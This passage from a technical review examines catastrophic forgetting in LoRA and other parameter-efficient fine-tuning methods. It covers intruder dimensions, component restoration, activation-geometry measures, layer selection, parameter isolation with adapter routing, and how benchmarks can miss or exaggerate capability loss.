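In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the components of models trained with each method. They used the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics, several instruction-tuned versions of the older LLaMA-7B, and RoBERTa-base, which they trained on six classification tasks.

The researchers took the ten strongest components of each fine-tuned matrix and compared the output direction of each with every output direction in the original matrix. They counted a component as an intruder dimension if its closest match had a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold. A component can be unlike every original direction even though those directions span the whole space. For example, a vector that overlaps equally with 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096, or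 about 0.016, with each.

The LoRA models had many intruder dimensions among their top components, while the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at every LoRA rank up to 256 but not at rank 2,048. A column-times-row product in a LoRA update becomes a top component if it is stronger than any component of the original matrix and points in an unrelated direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that an intruder's singular value grows gradually during training and that higher learning rates produce more intruders.

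Forgetting increased with the number of intruders. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97 for RoBERTa models trained with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates, and 0.59 for the Llama-2-7B models. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the target task in either case.

### The scaling test

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them in LoRA models that had finished training. In each matrix that had an intruder, they picked the one with the largest singular value and multiplied that value by a factor λ between 0 and 1, leaving everything else in place:

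*W* = *W*₀ + Δ*W* + (λ − 1)σ*uv*ᵀ

Here Δ*W* is the LoRA update and σ*uv*ᵀ is the intruder. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They then measured accuracy on the target task and the model's error in predicting text similar to its pretraining data. Forgetting is the rise in that error since the start of fine-tuning. The table gives relative changes in percent, so −33.3 means forgetting fell by a third.

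| Model, training data and LoRA rank | λ = 0.7: target | λ = 0.7: forgetting | λ = 0.3: target | λ = 0.3: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, math word problems, 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, math word problems, 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, math word problems, 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, programming exercises, 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
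| Llama-2-7B, programming exercises, 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference, 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |

Mildly weakening the intruder dimensions reduced forgetting by 7% to 33% in these runs, with little loss of performance on the target task. Weakening them more reduced forgetting further, but it also hurt target-task performance in some models. Strengthening them beyond their level after training increased forgetting.

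As a control in the RoBERTa models, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a pretrained component of similar strength. Forgetting rose, and target accuracy fell more sharply. This rules out the possibility that weakening any strong component helps. But weakening an intruder also moves the matrix back toward *W*₀, whereas weakening a pretrained component moves it further away. Moving back toward *W*₀ might itself explain the benefit, because Huang and colleagues recovered general scores by shrinking a whole update, as the previous section described. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the update other than the intruder.

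The results in the NeurIPS 2025 version of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* support a weaker claim than its abstract, which describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruder dimensions. The largest reduction in forgetting in any run was 52%, in RoBERTa with λ at 0.1, although other intruders in the same matrices may account for some of the rest. Top-ranking intruders also cannot explain forgetting in general, because the fully fine-tuned models had almost no such intruders and still forgot more than the LoRA models on every task.

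When RoBERTa was trained on the six tasks in sequence, the result reversed, and LoRA at every rank lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruders, lost it fastest. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged each task's LoRA update into the weights before starting a new one, and each task added more intruders. They also retrained the small classifier at the end of the network before each test, so the drop in accuracy could not come from a classifier that no longer fitted the activations.

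Pandey's BERT experiments suggested the opposite, but those LoRA models had learned little in the first place. Shuttleworth and colleagues chose settings that gave both methods similar accuracy on each task, so their result better shows what happens when someone merges one well-trained LoRA update after another. It does not apply to keeping a separate adapter for each task, which they recommend instead.

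### Putting the original components back

Li and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on the Qwen and Llama models from their six-method comparison. They replaced whole groups of components with the originals.

In the first experiment, restoring all the original singular values while keeping the new directions changed mathematics accuracy by less than one percentage point at the largest adapter sizes. Almost everything the models had learned was therefore in the directions.

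This fits a calculation in the same paper. A matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns can change in *mn* independent ways, and for small changes only min(*m*, *n*) of these alter the singular values. If a small update is in a random direction, the expected share of its squared size that goes into the singular values is min(*m*, *n*)/*mn*, or 1/max(*m*, *n*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the singular values would therefore move about 1/64 (1.6%) as far as the whole matrix. The measured ratio was 3–4% for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA on Llama, and about 11% for MiLoRA. LoRA therefore nearly preserves the singular values, which orthogonal fine-tuning preserves by design.

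Li and colleagues then sorted the components into top, middle and tail groups. They restored the original directions in one group at a time, keeping the fine-tuned directions in the other two and the original singular values throughout. They again measured forgetting as the rise in average negative log-probability on encyclopedia text. Restoring the top group reduced forgetting most for all six methods on both models, and the same held for an image generator. The top group had the largest effect even in cases where restoring it changed the weights less than restoring another group did.

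The table shows what restoring the top group did to the mathematics models. Accuracy is in percentage points on grade-school word problems.

| Method | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: forgetting | Llama: accuracy | Llama: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −1.0 | −0.003 | −27.4 | −0.025 |
| DoRA | −0.2 | −0.003 | −27.0 | −0.023 |
| Orthogonal | +1.0 | −0.007 | −19.0 | −0.034 |
| HRA | −77.6 | −0.003 | −11.1 | −0.089 |
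| MiLoRA | 0.0 | −0.004 | −5.8 | −0.049 |
| PiSSA | −87.3 | −0.011 | −71.2 | −0.063 |

On Llama, LoRA had raised the negative log-probability by 0.049, so restoring the top group reversed about half of the forgetting. With PiSSA, restoring that group reversed nearly all of the forgetting (0.063 out of 0.065), but accuracy also collapsed because the top components are the ones PiSSA trains.

This result and the scaling test both indicate that changes among the strongest components cause much of the damage. Restoration is less promising as a repair, since it lowered mathematics accuracy for every method on Llama. The components also depend on one another. Restoring the middle group on Llama made forgetting worse by 0.016 for LoRA and 0.020 for DoRA, even though every restored direction came from the starting model. The resulting matrix matches neither the starting model's nor the fine-tuned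 model's, and its old and new directions are not necessarily at right angles.

The Qwen results for PiSSA and HRA also show that the encyclopedia measure can miss a large loss of capability. After the restoration, both models predicted ordinary text better than before, yet they had lost most of their ability to solve word problems.

Preserving the geometry of the weights did not predict retention. On Llama at the largest size, PiSSA changed the angles between weight vectors less than LoRA did, but it caused more forgetting with every random seed (0.065 on average, compared with 0.049 for LoRA).

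### Relations between activations

Huang and colleagues view geometry more favourably in *PEFT-Arena*, mainly because they look at activations instead of weights. They ran prompts from their three general benchmarks through the starting model and 20 supervised fine-tuned models, some trained with PEFT and some with full fine-tuning. They recorded activations at four places in layer 9 and four in layer 18.

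Their main measure treats the activations as a cloud of points. It rotates the fine-tuned cloud to fit the original as closely as possible and reports the remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes residual. They factor out rotation because it preserves all distances and angles between points, so it need not do harm. A related measure, pairwise distortion, compares the cosine similarities between pairs of activations before and after training. A third, centered kernel alignment (CKA), summarizes in a single score how similar the relations between activations are before and after training, with 1 as a perfect match.

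Models with more distorted activations had generally forgotten more. The correlation with forgetting was 0.71 for the Procrustes residual, 0.49 for pairwise distortion and −0.76 for CKA. The table gives averages for one of the eight places, a feed-forward matrix in layer 18.

| Method | Procrustes residual | CKA | General points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
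| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

The residual matches forgetting well for the methods at the two extremes, orthogonal fine-tuning and PiSSA, but not for those in between. Full fine-tuning had a lower residual than LoRA, or the same one, at all eight places, yet it forgot more. The correlations also rest on fewer independent cases than their 160 measurements suggest, because the measurements come from 20 models and each model's forgetting score is counted eight times.

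The size of the shift in a matrix's outputs was a poor predictor of forgetting. At the same feed-forward matrix, orthogonal fine-tuning shifted the outputs for general prompts about six times as much as LoRA did, measured by squared distance, but caused less forgetting.

Both research groups found that PiSSA badly damages a model, and both link forgetting to disturbing the model's strongest original components. They disagree about whether preserving geometric structure protects a model. Huang and colleagues attribute orthogonal fine-tuning's good results to the structure it preserves, while Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for orthogonal methods once each method had its own learning rate.

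Part of the disagreement arises because one group measured weight geometry and the other measured activation geometry. Rotating the inputs to the earlier matrix [3 0; 0 1] by 90 degrees leaves the singular values at 3 and 1, but the combined matrix triples differences along the second input axis instead of the first. Two prompts that differed only along the first axis end up a third as far apart as before. A method can therefore preserve the geometry of the weights perfectly and still distort the relations between activations, so weight geometry could predict little even if activation geometry predicts more.

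The remaining disagreement is about whether distortion causes forgetting. If *PEFT-Arena*'s shared learning rate was too high for some methods, it would have increased both distortion and forgetting, even if neither caused the other. Huang and colleagues call their measures diagnostics, not a complete causal theory.

### Why the place of the adapter matters

A change in one layer alters the input to every layer after it, so the same update can have different effects at different depths. *The impact of LoRA on Oversmoothing* analyses this in a simplified mathematical model of attention that treats tokens as interacting particles and LoRA as a small low-rank disturbance. Its results suggest two thresholds for forgetting, one for the size of the disturbance and one for the number of layers. Below them, the tokens stay close to the paths they would take without LoRA.

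In a preliminary experiment in *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics problems, a single layer at a time. Training some layers gave larger gains on the target task, and training others caused larger losses elsewhere.

Choosing layers by training each one separately would be too slow, so they ran 100 training questions through the starting model and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output at the last token. A low similarity means that the layer changes the activation's direction a lot. They attached LoRA adapters only to layers with a similarity below 0.85. These tended to be the layers where small weight changes had the most effect on the probability of the correct target answers (the rank correlation between similarity and this sensitivity ran from −0.76 to −0.91). The criterion therefore picks layers that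 are useful for the target task, but it doesn't take old abilities into account.

The table shows averages after mathematics training. Commonsense is the average of three question sets, and the random version adapted the same number of layers as the selective one.

| Model | Start: commonsense | All layers: math / commonsense | Random layers: math / commonsense | Selected layers: math / commonsense |
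|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, applying LoRA to all layers lowered the commonsense average from 59.1% to 43.8%, while applying it to selected layers lowered it only to 58.1%. Most of that benefit came from adapting fewer layers, since adapting randomly chosen layers gave 56.7%. Careful selection mattered more in the other three models. On Mistral-7B, adapting random layers recovered 1.5 points and adapting selected layers recovered 9.2, but the selective version still scored 18 points below the starting model.

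Some of these scores probably reflect how the models answered as well as what they knew. Ordinary LoRA training on code raised Llama-3-8B's commonsense average from 32.0% to 61.7%. Pang and colleagues call such gains positive transfer, but programming exercises are unlikely to double a model's commonsense knowledge. The training may just have taught the model to answer in a form that the scorer accepts. After mathematics training with all-layer LoRA, the same model scored 18.5% on Social IQa, a three-option test. Guessing would give about 33%, and a model that had only lost knowledge should not do that much worse than chance.

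The study is also somewhat at odds with the other findings on PiSSA. On Llama-3.2-3B, PiSSA in all layers kept the commonsense average at 59.0%, compared with 43.8% for LoRA, even though PiSSA trains exactly the components that Li and colleagues found most sensitive.

Adjusting layers after training can help too. Huang and colleagues found that orthogonal fine-tuning changed the later layers of Qwen much more than the early ones. They shrank each layer's update to match the weakest update, which raised the general score after mathematics training from 44.4% to 46.9% and the mathematics score from 46.9% to 47.8%. The uniform shrinking described earlier did slightly better on both scores. For LoRA at rank 8, matching the weakest update raised the general score from 39.2% to 43.1% and the mathematics score from 42.5% to 44.9%.

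### Can an internal measure replace a behavioural test?

Shuttleworth and colleagues propose a test that needs no data, which is to choose the model with fewer intruder dimensions when two models do equally well on the target task. This is reasonable for comparing two LoRA runs on the same starting model. It would usually pick the wrong model when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning produces almost no top-ranking intruders but tends to cause more forgetting after a single task.

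The measures do best in the narrowest comparisons, as their rank correlations with forgetting show:

| Internal measure | Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of intruders (Shuttleworth and colleagues) | RoBERTa, one task, one LoRA rank, several learning rates | 0.97 |
| Number of intruders (Shuttleworth and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B during training on mathematics and code | 0.59 |
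| Procrustes residual (Huang and colleagues) | 20 models, several PEFT methods and full fine-tuning | 0.57 |
| CKA (Huang and colleagues) | The same 20 models | −0.71 |
| Unevenness of the change across original components (Huang and colleagues) | 76 models, PEFT and full fine-tuning | 0.33 |

None of these studies set a cutoff on one group of models and then used it to predict losses in another, and an internal measure would need that evidence to replace benchmark scores. A developer who measures a Procrustes residual of 0.16 cannot convert it into an expected loss of capability or tell whether the model lost arithmetic or French. The activation measures also require prompts that exercise the abilities in question, and anyone who has those prompts can check the model's answers with little extra work.

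Even a perfect measurement of relations between activations would not be enough to determine the kind of loss. To show why, the table applies Huang and colleagues' pairwise distortion to the two outputs of the two-by-two network from the first section.

| Network | Right answers | Pairwise distortion | Can a later step recover both answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ alone | 2 of 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 1 of 2 | 0 | Yes |
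| With *b* = (0, 1.5) | 1 of 2 | 0.83 | Yes |
| With *b* = (−1, 1) | 1 of 2 | 1 | No |

Low distortion doesn't guarantee that behaviour is unchanged. The rotated network has no distortion, but it gets a question wrong because its final step still uses the old directions. High distortion also doesn't establish that a capability is gone, since the network with *b* = (0, 1.5) is heavily distorted but still contains the information.

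Internal measures are more useful for deciding what to test or repair. A developer with dozens of LoRA checkpoints could use the number of intruder dimensions to choose a few for full testing, or find layers with unusually large updates and shrink those updates. Either way, the developer would still need to check the model's answers to confirm that it has kept the old capability.

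## Does keeping the original weights intact guarantee the capability?

If the original weights never change, testing a fine-tuned model's old abilities can seem unnecessary. Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, gives the reasoning in one line: "the base model is frozen, so there is nothing to forget." This runs together three claims that need different checks:

- The stored weights are unchanged. Comparing the weight files before and after training settles this.
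- Removing the adapter restores the starting model. Running the model with the adapter off and comparing its outputs with the original's settles this.
- The system in use still has the capability. Only a test of the system as people run it, with its adapter on, can settle this.

Freezing all the original weights makes the starting model recoverable if someone can still remove the adapter. It doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the capability with the adapter in place, as the two-by-two network in the first section showed.

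### Giving each task its own parameters

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* that training only a few parameters does not by itself protect one task from the next. Successive tasks can still overwrite the same parameters. Parameter isolation prevents this by giving each task its own parameters, which later training does not change.

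An early version, from Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, divides up the weights of a single image classifier:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest half or three quarters of the weights in each layer to zero, then retrain the others to recover the lost accuracy.
3. Freeze those surviving weights and train the zeroed ones on the second task. The frozen weights still take part in the computation.
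4. Zero some of the second task's own weights, retrain the rest, freeze them, and use the freed weights for a third task.

In a filter with 25 weights, for example, zeroing 15 leaves 10 for the first task. Those 15 are then trained on the second task, and 5 of them are zeroed again, which leaves 10 for the second task and 5 for the third. The system stores a mask that records which weights each task uses. When the first task is selected, the mask switches off the weights trained for later tasks, so accuracy on the first task does not change.

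But PackNet does not preserve the starting model. Zeroing half the weights and retraining the rest raised the error on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 28.42% to 29.33%. Zeroing three quarters raised it to 30.87%. PackNet protects only this altered network from later tasks. It also isn't parameter-efficient, since the second task trains at least half of the weights.

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, leave every weight unchanged and train only a mask for each task. Each weight gets a trainable score, and the network uses only the weights whose scores are above a threshold. With the mask (0, 1, 1, 0), the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) act as (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). After training, the scores are no longer needed, and each task's mask takes one bit per weight, about 3% of the network's size. On a test of recognizing car models, the masked network had an error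 of 11.87%, compared with 12.49% for a separately fine-tuned network. The ImageNet error stayed at 28.42% because the system applies no mask for ImageNet, so that figure doesn't measure how well the network recognizes ImageNet photographs with the car mask on.

Prompt pools keep the whole network frozen and store new learning in short trained vectors, as prompt tuning does. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, in which each prompt has a trained vector called a key. The system first runs an image through the frozen model without any prompt and uses the output as a query. It then picks the prompts whose keys are closest to the query, puts them in front of the image's own vectors, and runs the model again. Training on a new task can change a prompt that an earlier task uses, so the tasks are only partly isolated. Later methods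 such as DualPrompt give each task its own prompt.

Full isolation now works for very large language models too. In *Microfitting*, Ryan, Devine and colleagues (2026) train one rank-16 LoRA adapter for each business document on a frozen 284-billion-parameter model. They generate 40 practice questions per document, and each adapter has 12.7 million parameters. Each request specifies a document, and the system loads that document's adapter and puts the document in the prompt. Adding a new document does not change the earlier adapters.

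Even with a frozen base and the right adapter loaded, the system got some questions wrong that the base model had answered correctly. Among the questions the base model got right, the system missed 5% of those involving one to three items from a document and 40% of those involving 11 to 15 items, although the latter group had only 31 questions in total. The reported rates imply that accuracy over all 198 questions rose from 40% to 62% even though nearly a quarter of the base model's correct answers became wrong. These questions were about the adapter's own document, and Ryan and colleagues leave systematic tests on unrelated documents to future work, so the results don't show how an adapter affects the model's other abilities.

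Some researchers use "parameter isolation" for much weaker protection. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) lock the weights of a language model that seem most important, about 1% of the total, and train the rest. They revise the locked set every 500 steps because they found that different weights become important during training.

### Choosing the right parameters

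Isolated parameters are useful only if the system loads the right ones. A test checks this step only if the evaluator withholds the task's identity. In what Wang and colleagues call the task-incremental setting, the evaluator identifies the task, so the system always loads the right parameters. In the class-incremental setting, the system receives only the input and has to choose among the classes of every task so far. This setting is closer to ordinary use, where people rarely label their requests, but it also makes classification harder. After ten tasks of 20 classes each, the system must pick from 200 classes instead of 20, so some of the gap between scores in the two settings is not caused by loading the wrong parameters.

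Suppose the right adapter answers 90% of a task's questions correctly and a wrong adapter answers 40%. If the selector picks the right one 80% of the time, the system's accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% + 8% = 80%

The system has lost 10 points even though all its stored weights are intact. In general, the loss is the selector's error rate times the gap between the right and wrong adapters' scores, here 0.2 × 50 points. The capability still exists, but the system can't access it on misrouted questions. An evaluator who names the task will measure 90% and miss a loss that users experience. If the selector has to choose the adapter, the evaluator will measure 80% and may wrongly conclude that the adapter has deteriorated.

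By the same arithmetic, forgetting can develop as adapters are added. If the selector is right 95% of the time with five adapters, task accuracy is 87.5%. If the selector's accuracy falls to 80% as the collection grows, task accuracy drops by 7.5 points without any retraining. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) describes this mechanism in an image classifier with a rank-8 LoRA adapter for each task. Inputs that used to go to an old adapter can go to a new one, even though the features used for the choice have not changed. New tasks also change the final classifier that all the adapters share.

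Published methods for selecting prompts from a pool often choose the wrong one. *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several methods chose the prompt trained on an image's own task. Each dataset had ten tasks, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Selection method | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Prompt | 72.31 | 42.82 | 48.73 |
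| One query, one key per task | 70.55 | 45.15 | 49.14 |
| CPrompt | 75.36 | 64.00 | 69.37 |
| Multiple queries and keys | 82.24 | 77.97 | 82.28 |

The last method, the paper's own, runs the image with each task's prompt in turn and compares the results with a separate key for every class.

Tu and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes by taking the ImageNet-R images for which the single-key selector had chosen the wrong prompt and giving them the right one. Accuracy on those images rose from 62.06% to 88.68%. Some of this gain came not from recovering knowledge that the wrong prompt had hidden, but from the right prompt also indicating which task's classes to consider. With that hint, the model was even more accurate on these images than on those the selector had matched correctly.

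The simple formula still predicts the size of the effect well. Replacing the single-key selector with the paper's own raised the share of correct choices by 32.82 points. Multiplying that increase by the gap of 26.62 points gives a predicted accuracy gain of about 8.7 points, and the measured gain was 8.21.

Isolated prompts also show forgetting when the model isn't told at test time which task an input belongs to. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* that DualPrompt had a forgetting measure of 3.87 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.47 on ImageNet-R. Errors in choosing the prompt contribute to these figures, but so do changes in the shared classifier and the growing number of classes.

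There is less published evidence on selection for language models. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) compares automatic selection with an oracle that always uses the adapter trained on the true task. Choosing one adapter per input achieved 99.0% of the oracle's performance with a 7-billion-parameter model and 95.2% with a 13-billion-parameter model. In the out-of-distribution setting, performance fell to 81.8% and 78.3% of the oracle's. These percentages compare task scores, so the share of inputs matched to the correct adapter could be higher or lower.

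Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) has a frozen base of 744 billion parameters and four LoRA adapters, for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces. The chat adapter selects the adapter to answer each request. If the answer ends in a call to an outside tool, the same adapter handles the next turn, so a wrong choice would persist. The routing instructions include some benchmark families as examples, so routing may work better on those benchmarks than on ordinary requests. Mind Lab gives no separate routing results for two other benchmarks, PinchBench and ClawGym.

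Some systems combine adapters instead of choosing one. According to *Latent-LoRA* (2026), the earlier method O-LoRA adds up all its adapters when the task is unknown, so every adapter affects every input. Latent-LoRA weights each adapter by the estimated probability that the input belongs to its task. Heidari and colleagues combine the three most likely adapters, each at a third of its strength. They found that including the right adapter more often did not always improve accuracy, because the combination matters too. Each adapter was trained alone at full strength, and the combined network was not itself trained on any task.

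Inputs that belong to none of the tasks need a separate rule. The system in *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which handles descriptions of human movement, trains a small network for each adapter to reconstruct that adapter's typical inputs. It picks the adapter with the lowest reconstruction error, or a general adapter if every error is above its threshold. The fallback matters as much for retention as the choice among specialized adapters, because most of what the starting model could do lies outside the new tasks.

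### Seven adapters with the same score

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, report perfect retention in a small French model with 125 million parameters. They pretrained it for BabyLM, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words. Its main test has 1,761 pairs of Quebec French sentences, with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence in each pair. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

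The starting model scored 83.53%. The researchers then trained seven LoRA adapters for different tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and recognizing paraphrases, and each adapted model also scored 83.53%. Full fine-tuning on the yes-or-no questions lowered the score to 83.36%, a net loss of three pairs.

The seven scores are identical because the adapters were not used in the scoring. Wasserman and Beauchemin explain that the base weights are the same bit for bit and that the adapter weights do not enter the output head that computes the sentence probabilities. Adapters active in the layers below that head would have changed the activations reaching it, and seven different adapters would probably not have produced the same score to two decimal places.

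The result shows that the base weights are intact and the starting model is still available, but not whether the model can still judge grammar while an adapter is on. The comparison with full fine-tuning is also uneven, since the fully fine-tuned model was tested with its changes in place and the LoRA models were tested with their adapters off.

Wasserman and Beauchemin consider it better to guarantee a capability by design than to measure it afterwards. The guarantee holds for a system that loads an adapter only for the adapter's own task and uses the base model for everything else, provided the system always distinguishes the two cases correctly. If a system leaves the adapter on, they would need to repeat the grammar test with the adapter active.

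### A correction module that matches its base model

In Kishore's system, by contrast, the trained part helps produce the answers. The base is Gemma 4 E2B, whose text model has 4.65 billion parameters, all frozen. A module of 34 million parameters takes the base model's final activation vector, compresses it from 1,536 numbers to 128, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result to one number per token in the vocabulary. The system adds these numbers to the base model's token scores. Kishore trained the module on examples of the base model's errors, with a penalty for moving the token probabilities away from the base model's.

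The table gives the number of correct answers. The exam measures the target task, and all 60 of its questions appear word for word in the training data. MMLU tests general knowledge, and BoolQ tests reading comprehension.

| Test | Frozen base | Correction module | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 7 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| MMLU | 125 of 200 | 125 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| BoolQ | 144 of 200 | 144 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
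| Car-wash reasoning | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The matching scores are evidence of retention on these tests, unlike the seven identical scores in the French study. But totals can match even when answers changed, if gains and losses cancel out. Even if no answer changed, 200 questions are too few to rule out changes on up to about 1.5% of similar questions.

Freezing the base model cannot explain the good retention, because the LoRA baseline also froze it and lost between 17 and 75 percentage points. Another variant also kept the base frozen but added its correction at layer 7, so 27 frozen layers then processed the altered activations. After training to prefer correct answers over the base model's wrong ones, this variant scored 13% on a small MMLU sample and gave the same answer to every BoolQ question. This result comes from a single run, and Kishore did not keep the logs or checkpoint.

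A likelier explanation is that the module makes small changes at the end of the network, where no later layer can amplify them and they can reorder only tokens with nearly tied scores. The penalty may help too, although MMLU stayed at 62.5% in a run with a tenth of the penalty. That run also differed in rank and training length. The comparison with LoRA can't separate these causes, and the LoRA model also trained for longer and learned far more of the exam.

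On a fourth benchmark, HellaSwag, the base model and the corrected model both scored 0 out of 200 because the scoring program required a single letter from A to D and both models wrote full sentences. Kishore reports the fault and draws no conclusion from the score. The difference between the two models is zero, as it is for MMLU and BoolQ, so reported alone it would look like a fourth case of perfect retention. A model that had lost the ability entirely would also have scored 0. Random guessing among four options would get about 50 questions right, so the raw score of 0 is enough to show that something is wrong with the test.

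## Do standard benchmarks show the loss?

A benchmark score can correctly show a capability loss, correctly show no loss, miss a loss, or give a false alarm. Recent experiments offer a plausible example of each.

| Score | Capability | Case | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Lost | Qwen3-4B after training on tool use: general questions from 75% to 46% | Few (QLoRA) |
| Holds | Lost (a miss) | An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on legal data: two standard benchmarks slightly up, multilingual tests down 16.4% | All |
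| Falls | Kept (a false alarm) | Llama-3.2-3B after training on mathematics: 12% on a two-option test | Few (LoRA), and the same with all |
| Holds | Kept | Qwen3-8B after training on invented news: instruction following from 85.5% to 88.0%, mathematics from 79.7% to 81.3% | Few (LoRA) |

The second column is a judgement based on other scores. None of these experiments tested directly whether the model still stored the capability.

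### Losses that ordinary benchmarks reveal

An assistant that uses software tools usually receives a description of every tool with each request. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained two small models to plan without those descriptions, using a fixed set of 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. QLoRA is LoRA training on a frozen model with weights stored at reduced precision, in this case 8 bits each. At rank 32, the adapter made up 0.63% of the parameters for Gemma 4 E4B and 1.62% for Qwen3-4B.

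The training worked. One measure scores how closely the tools in the model's plan match those in a reference plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without tool descriptions, Gemma scored 0 before training and 0.64 after. The untrained model scored only 0.47 with the full descriptions in its prompt.

To measure retention, Shemla and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen3 on 100 unrelated multiple-choice questions: 40 from MMLU, 30 from ARC-Challenge and 30 from HellaSwag. Gemma's score fell from 84% to 67%, and Qwen3's fell from 75% to 46%. On HellaSwag alone, Qwen3 fell from 50% to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Using a smaller adapter, at rank 8, raised Gemma's score only to 69%.

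Reduced precision doesn't explain the drop in Gemma's score, because the untrained model scored 84% at 16-bit precision and 87% at 8-bit. An unusual answer format is also an unlikely explanation, because the models reasoned in writing and a second language model judged their final answers. But replies were limited to 512 tokens, so a model that had started writing longer replies could have run out of room before answering.

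Most results come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence that Qwen3 is more fragile than Gemma. But the scores fell too far for the choice of 100 test questions to explain the drop. Kishore's LoRA baseline also dropped sharply, losing about half of its correct answers on MMLU. Even a short, ordinary test can detect damage this broad.

### What CapTrack found beyond the usual scores

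Damage can also be uneven. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 existing benchmarks into a test suite that covers more than knowledge and skill. It has three groups of measures:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do under ideal prompting | Knowledge and skills, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rewording, unfamiliar subjects and other languages |
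| WILL: what it does by default | Willingness to answer, how much information it gives, length and style |
| HOW: how it carries out instructions | Following constraints, output format, tool use, consistency across turns, long inputs, citations |

Some benchmarks appear in more than one group. For example, the suite includes questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in their original wording, in a reworded form, and with a strict data format required for the answer. Comparing the results helps to distinguish lost knowledge from an inability to put the answer in the required format.

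Thede and colleagues report each result as a relative change from the starting model:

relative change = 100% × (score after − score before) / score before

Thede and colleagues measure change relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80% to 72% is a change of −10%, while a fall from 40% to 32% is a change of −20%, although both are eight points. This puts different quantities, such as accuracy and reply length, on one scale, but they acknowledge that it makes models with high starting scores look more stable. They call a change between −10% and −20% major and anything below −20% catastrophic.

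Another language model scores 14 of the 52 measures. Thede and colleagues recomputed the changes with several judge models, and the results for a given measure typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points.

The paper tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, after training on mixtures of general data and either legal or medical data. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers while limiting how far it moves from the starting model. The paper treats LoRA as a separate remedy, which implies that the main runs used full fine-tuning.

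The clearest example of a missed loss came from the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but fell by 16.4% on the multilingual tests, which consist of grade-school word problems in ten languages and questions about passages in six. MMLU-Pro and IFEval are in English, so a developer who ran only those two would not have detected a loss confined to other languages. Any gain from the legal training was also hard to see, because the model's score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% with every training method.

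The drifts differed greatly between model families. The table gives relative changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, averaged over the sizes in each family.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
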